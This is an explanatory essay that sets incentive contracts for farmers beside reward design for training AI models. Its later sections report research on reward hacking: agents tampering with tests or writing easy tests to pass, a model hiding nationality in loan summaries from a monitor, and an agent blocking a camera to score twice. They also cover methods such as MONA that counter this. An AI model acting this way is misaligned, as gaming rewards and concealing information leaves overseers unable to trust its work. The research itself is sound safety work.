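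Most of the advance went to farmers who never passed inspection. Of every 100 farmers offered the contract with the advance, 72 signed and 18 passed, so three-quarters of those who signed earned nothing beyond the advance. This contract still cost less per extra unburned acre than the standard one, but the comparison is weak because the standard contract's estimated effect, about two percentage points, could easily be zero, which would make its cost per extra acre infinite. Innovations for Poverty Action's *From Local Lessons to Global Scale* (2025), a review of conservation payments, concludes that the advance didn't clearly improve cost-effectiveness. Even so, the contract with the advance was cheap, at US$3,600 to US$5,400 per life saved.

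A larger programme would probably replace the inspectors with satellites, and Jack and colleagues warn that errors in the images would make payment riskier. Their own satellite model classified 82 per cent of plots correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on burned and unburned plots, a farmer with one plot would be paid 82 per cent of the time when he didn't burn and 18 per cent of the time when he did. Not burning would therefore raise his expected payment by only 0.64 × 800 = 512 rupees, rather than the promised 800. Random grading errors weaken an incentive by the same formula. The average farmer in the trial had nearly two plots, and a fire on either broke the contract. A farmer with two plots would go unpaid about a third of the time even if he burned neither.

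### What noise does to the best contract

How much of a farmer's pay should depend on an uncertain result? The standard economic model considers contracts of the form:

pay = s + b × result

Here s is a fixed payment and b is the share of the result's value that goes to the farmer. The result equals the farmer's effort e plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of v. Each unit of result is worth 1 to the payer. Effort costs the farmer ce²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and a higher c makes effort dearer. The farmer dislikes risk to a degree r, and values the contract at:

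s + be − ce²/2 − rb²v/2

The last term, the risk premium, grows with the square of b, so doubling the share of pay that depends on the result quadruples the premium. The payer is assumed not to mind risk, which is reasonable for a government that pays thousands of farmers with different luck.

The farmer chooses the effort at which one more unit costs as much as it earns, which is e = b/c. A higher b therefore buys more effort, but it also exposes the farmer to more risk, and the payer has to cover the premium or the farmer won't sign. The total gain, the value of the result minus the cost of effort and the premium, is largest when:

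b = 1 / (1 + rcv)

With r = 2 and c = 1, the best contract changes with the noise as follows:

| Risk aversion (r) | Noise (v) | Best b | Effort | Risk premium | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The premium is slightly smaller in the noisier case because the payer has cut b so far. Most of the harm comes from losing effort that is no longer worth paying for. If the payer had kept b at 0.67 when the noise rose to 2, the premium would be 0.89 and the total gain would be −0.44, so both sides together would be better off with no contract.

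If r is zero, b is 1 at any level of noise. A farmer who cares only about average income loses nothing when the payment varies from year to year. Similarly, a developer doesn't have to compensate a model in training for risk.

The payer can also reduce the noise. If the variance of 2 comes from independent counting errors, averaging eight counts reduces it to 0.25, and the best b rises from 0.20 to 0.67. Extra counts don't help against a drought, which affects every count. For that, the payer might compare each farm with its neighbours, as long as the drought hit them equally.

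### A precise measure of the wrong thing

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise in the model above, and its distortion. Distortion makes a smaller b optimal even if the farmer doesn't mind risk and every count is accurate.

The English plots of winter bird food show why. Suppose a farmer can raise the seed count in two ways, by growing food that birds can reach or by packing in plants so densely that they can't. Both add equally to the count and cost the same, but only the accessible food has any value. With c = 1, a farmer paid b for each unit of the count puts b units of effort into each. The useful work is worth b, and the two kinds of effort together cost b²/2 + b²/2 = b², so the total gain is:

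b − b²

The gain is largest at b = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Without the useless option, the best b would be 1 and the gain would be 0.5. If the payer ignored the distortion and set b at 1, the wasted effort would cancel the whole gain.

For any number of activities, the best rate is:

b = (f · g) / (g · g + rcv)

The list f gives the value that one unit of each activity adds, and the list g gives the amount that unit adds to the measure. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. In the example, f is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1), so the rate is 1/2 when r = 0. It falls to 0.4 when r = 2 and v = 0.25. If dense planting did half as much harm as the accessible food did good, f would be (1, −0.5), and the best rate with r = 0 would be 0.25. If the harm equalled the good, the best rate would be zero, and the payer should stop paying for the count.

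Counting the seeds eight times would not help with this problem, because the dense plants would be there at every count. The payer needs a different measure, such as the number of birds that feed on the plot.

In *Optimal design of pro-conservation incentives*, Zabel and Roe (2009) applied these ideas to environmental payments. They examined how four kinds of incentive payment should respond to distortion and to risks outside the landholder's control. A payer choosing what to measure may have to accept more of one problem to reduce the other. Whether a farmer mowed on the agreed date is nearly free of noise, but mowing late in a field with no wildflowers achieves little. A count of rare animals is close to what the payer wants but may depend mostly on the weather.

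### The butterfly near Landau

In the linear model, the fixed payment s does not increase effort because the farmer gets it for signing. A hybrid contract can do better by paying the fixed part only for a prescribed action. Derissen and Quaas (2013) worked out when this combination is best in *Combining performance-based and action-based payments to provide environmental goods under uncertainty*. Their case study is the scarce large blue, a butterfly found in meadows near Landau in south-western Germany. Its caterpillars first eat the flowers of one plant, great burnet, and then live in the nests of certain ants, so a farmer can mow at the right time and still get no butterflies.

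Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to pay for the mowing. But the farmer often knows more than the regulator about what the land can produce, which is a reason to pay for butterflies. Derissen and Quaas found that combining the two payments is best in most cases if the regulator doesn't mind risk. The combination's advantage over paying only for actions grows with the farmer's private knowledge, and its advantage over paying only for results grows with environmental uncertainty.

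A made-up example shows how a mixture can serve both purposes. A farmer has two meadows. Mowing at the right time costs her 80 euros per meadow and gives a 50 per cent chance of butterflies in the good meadow and a 10 per cent chance in the poor one. She knows which meadow is which, but the regulator doesn't.

| Contract | Average pay, good meadow (€) | Average pay, poor meadow (€) | Possible pay for either meadow (€) |
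|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for mowing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 for butterflies | 100 | 20 | 0 or 200 |
| 50 for mowing, 100 for butterflies | 100 | 60 | 50 or 150 |

If the farmer is paid for mowing, she enrols both meadows, although the poor one will seldom have butterflies. Under the outcome contract or the hybrid, she gains on average only from the good meadow, so she enrols only that one. The hybrid halves the swing in her pay compared with the outcome contract, which cuts the variance, and so the risk premium, to a quarter.

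Regulators may also dislike risk if they fear years in which the butterfly disappears. Derissen and Quaas found that such a regulator should pay less for results than one who cares only about the average outcome.

White and Hanley also recommend mixed contracts, even though they assume that farmers are indifferent to risk. Their reason is that a regulator can use two things it observes to infer a third. In their Australian example, the regulator can check how much bushland a farmer has fenced off and measure its condition from aircraft or satellites. It can then infer whether the farmer also weeded the bushland and kept the sheep out, which nobody can easily check directly.

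Suppose the improvement in the bush, y, is the square root of land times effort. The regulator can then calculate the effort:

effort = y² ÷ land

An improvement of 50 on 100 hectares takes 25 units of effort, so a contract that requires this land and this improvement also requires that effort, even if effort is not a written term. In the model, this contract does as well as one on land and effort, and slightly better than one on the improvement alone.

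The calculation works only if nothing else affects the bush. Suppose a farmer puts in 36 units of effort, enough for an improvement of 60, and a drought takes away 10. The regulator sees 50 and concludes that she put in 25. White and Hanley note that drought and fire make this bushland's condition highly variable, and that farmers' dislike of risk could matter there. They also cite Melkonyan and Taylor's work on American ranches, which found that paying for outcomes is best when the regulator can measure the land's condition perfectly, but that rules or subsidies for inputs may be better when it can't.

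### Looking for the risk premium in Kenya

If farmers dislike risk, they should ask for more money when payment depends on results. A tender can test this because farmers name their own price. *Action-Based versus Outcome-Based Payments for Environmental Services* (Andeltová, Wünscher and colleagues, 2015) reports on two tenders for tree-planting contracts in central Kenya. The final payment depended on keeping the soil around the trees moist in one tender and on how many trees survived in the other.

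Andeltová and colleagues found no significant difference between the two contracts in bids, tree survival or overall cost-effectiveness. This is only weak evidence against the prediction. They suspected that farmers in these small communities shared information and bid strategically. If farmers ask for what they think they can get, their bids don't show how much compensation they need for bearing the risk. Most of the trees also survived under both contracts. In the linear model the premium is proportional to the variance, so farmers who expect nearly all their trees to live would charge only a small premium.

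Men and women also bid differently, which the average doesn't show. *Action-based and outcome-based payments for environmental services* (Andeltová, 2018) analysed the same experiment and found that women bid significantly more under the outcome contract than under the action contract. A later article, *Gender aspects in action- and outcome-based payments for ecosystem services* (Andeltová, Catacutan and colleagues, 2019), linked this to a difference in how men and women saw the risk. The women had reason to be wary, because fewer of their trees survived even though they put in more effort. Neighbours in the area help each other with farm work, and the women may have received less help than they gave. If so, a payment for surviving trees would have penalised them for something they couldn't control, while a payment for moist soil would have rewarded their work.

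The outcome contract made farmers more likely to do work that should help trees survive, but it had no measurable effect on survival. Andeltová also found that more trees survived where the payment was higher. This suggests a risk in using tenders to cut windfalls, because a farmer paid the lowest price they will accept may also take less care.

An earlier experiment in western Kenya did find a premium. *The Role of Risk in Conservation Auctions for Outcome-Based Payments* (Andeltová, Holm-Mueller and Wünscher, 2012) reported that uncertainty about the outcome raised the cost of the contracts. Uncertainty about farm income instead made people keener to take part and willing to accept less, although this effect weakened as the auction was repeated. A conservation payment can work like insurance for someone whose harvest might fail, but only if it arrives in bad years as well as good. A drought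 that kills the maize may also kill the trees, so a payment for results can fail when the farmer needs it most, whereas a payment for watering would still come.

### A reward that farmers could walk away from

In Zambia, uncertainty made farmers more willing to sign up. In *Technology adoption under uncertainty*, Oliva, Jack and colleagues offered 1,314 cotton farmers 50 seedlings of a tree that fertilises the soil, at prices from nothing to 12,000 kwacha (about a day's wages). Each farmer could also draw a card for a reward of up to 150,000 kwacha (about US$30). The reward was paid only if at least 35 of the trees were alive a year later, and farmers who gave up faced no penalty.

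Innovations for Poverty Action's review describes this as a scheme whose incentives "rewarded planting rather than survival". The contract did the reverse. The discount on seedlings helped farmers to start, but the reward depended entirely on living trees, as J-PAL's *The Timing and Effectiveness of Subsidies for Agricultural Technology Adoption in Zambia* correctly reports. Survival was low, but it rose with the reward:

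| Reward for 35 living trees (kwacha) | Farmers who reached 35 (%) | Farmers with no living trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 49 |
| Up to 70,000 | 21 | 40 |
| Over 70,000 | 32 | 30 |

These figures cover only farmers who took the seedlings. They suggest that about two-fifths of those who earned a large reward (13 out of 32) would have kept enough trees alive without it.

Even at full price, 71 per cent of farmers took the seedlings. Oliva and colleagues explain this by what farmers learned later. When they signed, they didn't know how much the work would cost them, because a relative might fall ill or another crop might need attention. Suppose the reward is 100,000 kwacha and looking after the trees will cost either 40,000 or 160,000 in lost time, with equal chances. A farmer who had to see it through would break even on average, so wouldn't pay anything for seedlings. One who can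 quit makes 60,000 in the good case and loses nothing more in the bad one. The chance is worth 30,000, well above the price of the seedlings. If the cost were certain to be 100,000, the seedlings would be worth nothing to either farmer. (The example leaves out the trees' benefit to the soil.)

So more uncertainty can lead more people to sign up and more of them to give up later. Oliva and colleagues estimate that 26 per cent more farmers took seedlings when they were free to quit than would have under a contract that bound them to a number of trees at the start.

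This doesn't show that the farmers were indifferent to risk. Oliva and colleagues assume they were, because the sums were small, and argue that some dislike of risk would weaken the effect without reversing it. The experiment also had no group paid for watering or weeding, so it can't show how much more farmers would want in exchange for being paid by results.

It shows that the timing of bad news matters. A farmer who learns in the first month that the work will be too expensive can stop and lose little, but one who tends the trees all year and then loses them to pests has already done the work. The linear model prices this second risk. Some of it averages out across 50 trees. If each tree lives or dies independently, raising its chance of survival from 60 to 80 per cent raises the chance that at least 35 survive from about 10 to 97 per cent, so a careful farmer is fairly safe. But drought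 and pests usually strike many trees at once, and then having 50 trees offers much less protection.

The freedom to walk away also explains why so many farmers in Punjab signed a contract that few of them kept. Farmers paid nothing to sign and faced no penalty under the contract for burning, so they could sign first and decide after the harvest whether to burn. A payer can't learn much from how many farmers sign on those terms about whether they will accept the risk of a results-based contract.

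## Long tasks with one final reward: risk, guessing and payment for progress

Standard training raises a model's average reward however much the rewards vary, so a developer doesn't need to add a risk premium. Uncertain results are still a drawback for the developer, because failed attempts use computing time and may teach the model nothing.

### Twenty steps and one reward

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. A single wrong step ruins the attempt, and only complete success earns a reward. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a chain of this kind:

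chance that one attempt succeeds = ε^H

chance that all K attempts in a group fail = (1 − ε^H)^K

Here ε is the chance of getting a step right and H is the number of steps. With 20 steps and an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, an attempt succeeds about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the algorithm compares sixteen attempts, as DeepSeek's did, all sixteen fail about 83 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them.

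| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed (%) | Groups of 16 that all fail (%) | Average attempts before a group contains a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 83 | 94 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 99.8 | about 7,500 |

The waste is worst at the start of training. If the model improved to 90 per cent success per step, every attempt at the 20-step task would fail in only 13 per cent of groups. But it has to learn from attempts made at its lower starting rate, where a failed attempt typically contains about 16 correct steps that earn no credit.

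Attempts that carry no signal also weaken the updates from the others. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that the algorithm averages over every attempt in a batch, so if half carry no signal, the update is half as large. In the agent training it describes, about 40 per cent of the batch carried no signal. Stopping some attempts partway through cut this to about 28 per cent and made the updates 16 per cent stronger.

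*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. This doesn't show that the wasted attempts lowered performance, since a model that is weaker for any reason will fail more often.

One remedy is to make more attempts at each task. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that a group of attempts a few times larger can restore the signal without changing the reward. In the 20-step example, a group of 64 would contain a success 52 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a group of 16. The larger group would also use four times as much computing, and a success would still take 87 attempts on average.

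The paper also points out a drawback of the extra weight this kind of training gives to a lone success. If the model succeeded partly by luck, the update reinforces its poor choices along with its good ones.

### Guessing when unsure

The Zambian farmers who took seedlings faced no penalty for failing, so it made sense for them to start even if they doubted they would finish. A model faces similar terms when a right answer scores one and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is one reason why models state falsehoods so confidently. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in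 three attempts.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation:

average score from answering = c − k(1 − c)

Here c is the chance that the answer is right and k is the penalty for a wrong one. Answering beats "I don't know" only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, that means above 75 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67 per cent.)

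The penalty lowers the average reward for doubtful answers, so it works even if the model has no aversion to loss. But too large a penalty can stop the model from learning to answer correctly. Suppose a model at the start of training is right 20 per cent of the time and can't tell which answers are right. With a penalty of 3, each answer earns 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 on average, so training favours "I don't know" every time. Once the model stops answering, the algorithm has no correct answers to reinforce.

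Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine scored answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, as some school and university entrance exams do. A model could then answer more freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. If the instructions don't mention the penalty, no single level of caution suits every test.

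This works only if the model has some sense of how likely it is to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without instructions about a threshold, the model answered when its confidence was above about 39 per cent. That would be the best policy if an error lost the model about 0.63 points, so Gemma was more cautious than a model maximising a right-or-wrong score would be. When the researchers gave Gemma a threshold, it followed the instruction only in part. It gave its own confidence about two-thirds of the weight it should have, so it declined to answer too often.

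### Paying for progress

A developer can also reward progress during the task, so that failed attempts earn something, but this is easy to get wrong. If a coding agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass, it can repeatedly break and fix the same test, earning another 0.1 each time. A forest scheme that paid for every tree planted and deducted nothing for trees felled would have the same fault.

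In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state of the task a number, its potential Φ, which estimates how close that state is to the goal. The bonus for a step is the change in potential:

bonus = Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before it)

Breaking the test now costs exactly what fixing it earns. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, any loop that returns to its starting state earns zero. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to:

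(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_(H−1)) = Φ_H − Φ₀

When the bonuses are added up, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the developer also sets the potential at the end to zero, the bonuses total −Φ₀, whatever the model did along the way. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that, for tasks of limited length, the average reward with bonuses equals the average final reward minus a constant, so the best policy stays the best.

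The potential doesn't have to be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds for any potential that is zero at the end of the task. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, describes exact shaping as rarely practical because nobody knows the true potential, but a poor estimate mainly makes the bonuses less helpful.

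Exact shaping has a more serious drawback when the algorithm compares whole attempts. All failed attempts at a task start from the same potential and end at zero, so they all receive the same total, −Φ₀. The algorithm therefore learns no more from a group of sixteen failures than it would without the bonuses. Exact shaping helps only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) avoids this problem by giving up the guarantee. The method divides an attempt into segments and measures after each one how far the work so far matches a reference solution. The reward for each segment is the increase in that measure. A failed attempt therefore still gets credit for its progress, and sixteen failed attempts can receive sixteen different scores.

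However, partial credit can lead training to favour an approach that never finishes a task. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the task's 20 parts completed. One approach always completes 18 parts and earns 0.9. Another completes all 20 half the time, earning 1, and only four the rest of the time, earning 0.2. Its average is 0.6, so training favours the first approach. If unfinished attempts earned only 0.3 times the fraction completed, and finishing still earned 1, the averages would be 0.27 and 0.53, and training would favour the second.

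Simpler bonuses have similar problems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus for every step can reward a model for prolonging the task. Giving a bonus only once for each milestone prevents the model from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which attempts receive the most reward.

### Predicting success after each step

Instead of choosing the potential by hand, a developer can train a model to predict the chance of success from each point in a task, then reward each step for the change in that prediction. The grader that DeepMind trained on final answers in 2022 made such predictions.

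In the 20-step task, the chance of success is 1.2 per cent at the start, 11 per cent after ten correct steps and 80 per cent after nineteen. Suppose the model gets twelve steps right and the thirteenth wrong. The predicted chance of success rises from 0.012 to 0.168 over the first twelve steps and then falls to zero. The correct steps receive a total reward of about 0.156, and the mistake receives −0.168. With a single final reward, all thirteen steps would have received zero.

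The predictor needs successful attempts to learn from, and they are rare at first. Developers can produce more by starting some attempts from partly finished work. With five steps left, the model in the example succeeds 33 per cent of the time. The chances of success change as the model improves, so developers have to keep updating the predictor.

It is less clear whether the guarantee still holds after those updates. The paper on vision-language guidance says it does. *Length Value Model* (2026) says the standard result no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The telescoping sum can reconcile these claims. The bonuses still cancel if each state in an attempt has one recorded potential, used for both the end of one step and the start of the next, but not if the predictor changes between those two uses.

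Even an accurate predictor reproduces any flaw in the final reward. If a coding agent is more likely to pass after it tampers with the tests, the predictor will score the tampering as progress. The agent is then rewarded as soon as it tampers, which makes tampering easier to learn.

### Step rewards that keep the best outcome

Step rewards can preserve the best policy without taking the potential-based form. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition. At every point in the task, any action that leads to the highest total of step rewards must also lead to the best final outcome. Rewards that meet this condition can be any size. The condition nearly restates the aim, but it shows developers what to check, and step rewards that seem sensible individually can fail it.

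Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B and starts out 70 per cent sure of A. It can run tests, each of which gives the correct result 65 per cent of the time. One result in favour of B lowers its confidence in A to 56 per cent, so it would still answer A, and the test hasn't helped. Two results in favour of B lower it to 40 per cent and change the answer. With two tests the model is right 74 per cent of the time instead of 70. If the reward for each step is only the immediate gain in accuracy, the first test gets no reward. If each test also carries a penalty, a model trained this way answers without testing.

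Wu and colleagues ran experiments on problems like this one that were simple enough that they could calculate the best policy. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while models trained on one-step rewards behaved most like a rule for planning only one step ahead. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same difference when the problems were written in ordinary language.

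They also varied how much credit each step received for later progress, from none (0) to full credit (1). The learned behaviour became closer to the best policy than to the short-sighted rule when the credit reached a level between 0.5 and 0.7. The step rewards met the condition in every test case once the credit reached a level between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers wrote the step-reward formulas by hand, so it remains unclear how often a learned grader would meet the condition.

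### Paying farmers for predicted results

Some economists have also proposed paying farmers according to predictions. *Implementing result-based agri-environmental payments by means of modelling* (Bartkowski, Droste and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which a computer model uses data on a farm's soil, weather and crops to predict the environmental effect of each practice the farmer might adopt. The larger the predicted effect, the higher the payment offered. The farmer chooses one of the offers and receives the agreed sum for carrying out the work, whatever happens afterwards. A pilot in the Saginaw Bay watershed in Michigan paid farmers this way for predicted improvements in water quality.

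The farmer no longer bears the risk of bad weather, and the payer doesn't have to measure every field, but the payer takes on the risk that the predictions are wrong. Bartkowski and colleagues suggest measuring water quality for the whole watershed, comparing it with the total of the predictions and correcting the model. They acknowledge that a farmer who invents a better practice earns nothing extra until researchers add it to the model, which usually takes years. Farmers who can try out options in the software may also discover which practices it overrates, much as learning agents find a grader's weaknesses during training.

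The scheme pays for improvement over the land's present condition, which should limit windfalls but also gives farmers a reason to let the land deteriorate before they enrol. Suppose the scheme pays 100 euros for each point of predicted improvement. A farmer who can raise a field from 50 points to 60 would earn 1,000 euros. Letting the field fall to 45 before enrolling would increase the payment to 1,500 euros for the same final condition.

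The payer could instead measure improvement from a standard baseline, such as the 50 points expected under normal good farming. Degrading the field would then earn nothing extra. But a neighbour who raised a field from 58 to 60 would receive 1,000 euros, including a windfall of 800 for the eight points the field already had above the baseline.

Critics of results payments call the first problem "slay for pay". Bartkowski (2021), in *Don't throw efficiency out with the bathwater*, replies that restoring damaged soil also costs money, so the temptation to damage it first may be weaker than critics suppose. He adds that action payments have their own selection problem, because farmers tend to enrol the land where a practice costs them least rather than where it does the most good. He also sees a case for a smaller payment to farmers who adopted good practices early, since they might otherwise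 abandon those practices.

Potential-based shaping rewards improvement in the same way, with a total reward of Φ_H − Φ₀. The starting point causes no problem there because the developer chooses it and the model can't lower it in advance. But the model could lower it if one attempt left behind files that the next attempt started from.

### Judging an action before its result

Safety is a separate reason to judge actions by what people expect of them. Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made this case in its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on similar grounds.

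The essay argues that some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, don't produce a result in time to train on. It also argues that where results do exist, a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Ought's answer was to divide long tasks into short ones that people could demonstrate or judge without waiting for the final result. A business adviser, for example, would learn to imitate decisions that looked good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, rather than decisions that turned out to be profitable.

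Ought also recognised the main obstacle, which is that training directly on a result nearly always gives a better score on it. Systems trained this way had already overtaken more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. DeepSeek's success with answer rewards in 2025 continued the trend.

### Removing the credit for later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The difference from ordinary training lies in what counts towards each step:

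ordinary training: credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_H

MONA: credit for step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here r is the reward at a step, and approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

Step feedback alone doesn't have this effect. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that people now usually take process supervision to mean rewarding individual steps while still maximising the sum of the rewards. An early step can then earn credit for making later rewards easier to get.

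In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct, and the second measured what share of them the code passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the code passes all the easy ones and only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits the first step only with its own reward, which is 0.9 in both cases.

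The model did learn to write overly simple tests under ordinary training. With MONA it received less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods, so the improvement came from removing the credit for later steps. A farmer who degrades land before enrolling follows a similar two-step plan. A developer can leave later rewards out of the calculation, but no contract can make the farmer ignore next year's payment.

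In a second experiment, on hidden information, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality. Its rewritten applications rarely mentioned nationality, but they described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its accuracy.

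A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in its wording. They think it did so because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

### When approval depends on results

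In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of each summary on how accurately a fixed copy of a model made the decision after reading it. The hidden signals came back, because a summary with the right tone led the fixed copy to the right answer. MONA therefore rules out step rewards based on observed success, including those from a predictor trained on outcomes. Such a predictor lets an agent learn long tasks with less training, but it also restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

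Human or model approval is another way to reduce the number of samples needed. If an overseer judged each of the 20 steps separately, a group of sixteen tries at one step would contain both right and wrong ones about 97 per cent of the time. Lindner told AXRP that MONA helped models discover good first steps in some experiments, but he also expected the approval to be expensive. Judging every step of sixteen full attempts would take 320 verdicts.

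MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It can also earn more reward by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

The method can also reduce performance, since a model won't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which leading players first took for a blunder and later admired. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

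Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that move 37 was a good example, because Lee and the commentators had taken it seriously at the time. He thought an overseer able to look ten moves ahead could approve many of the unusual moves Go programs have discovered. Lindner expected MONA to take models well beyond human skill in some areas, since people can often recognise a good research proposal they would not have thought of. The two discussed testing this on Go, but it was still only an idea.

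The length of a step affects both safety and performance. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for an hour and judging its approach, rather than a day and judging the result. He would choose the longest period in which the agent couldn't do irreparable harm. He also said the paper lacked a realistic test, because nobody would train a real coding agent the way the experiment did.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, followed up the original paper's third experiment, in which an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The first two columns below come from the original experiment's published data. For the third, Heath replaced the exact approval with a simple model trained to predict whether behaviour was intended.

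| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice (%) | 91.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the task as intended (%) | 7.7 | 99.9 | 11.9 |

The learned approval prevented cheating but also left the agent unable to do the task most of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance to cheat with two, so longer training might produce either more honest work or more cheating.
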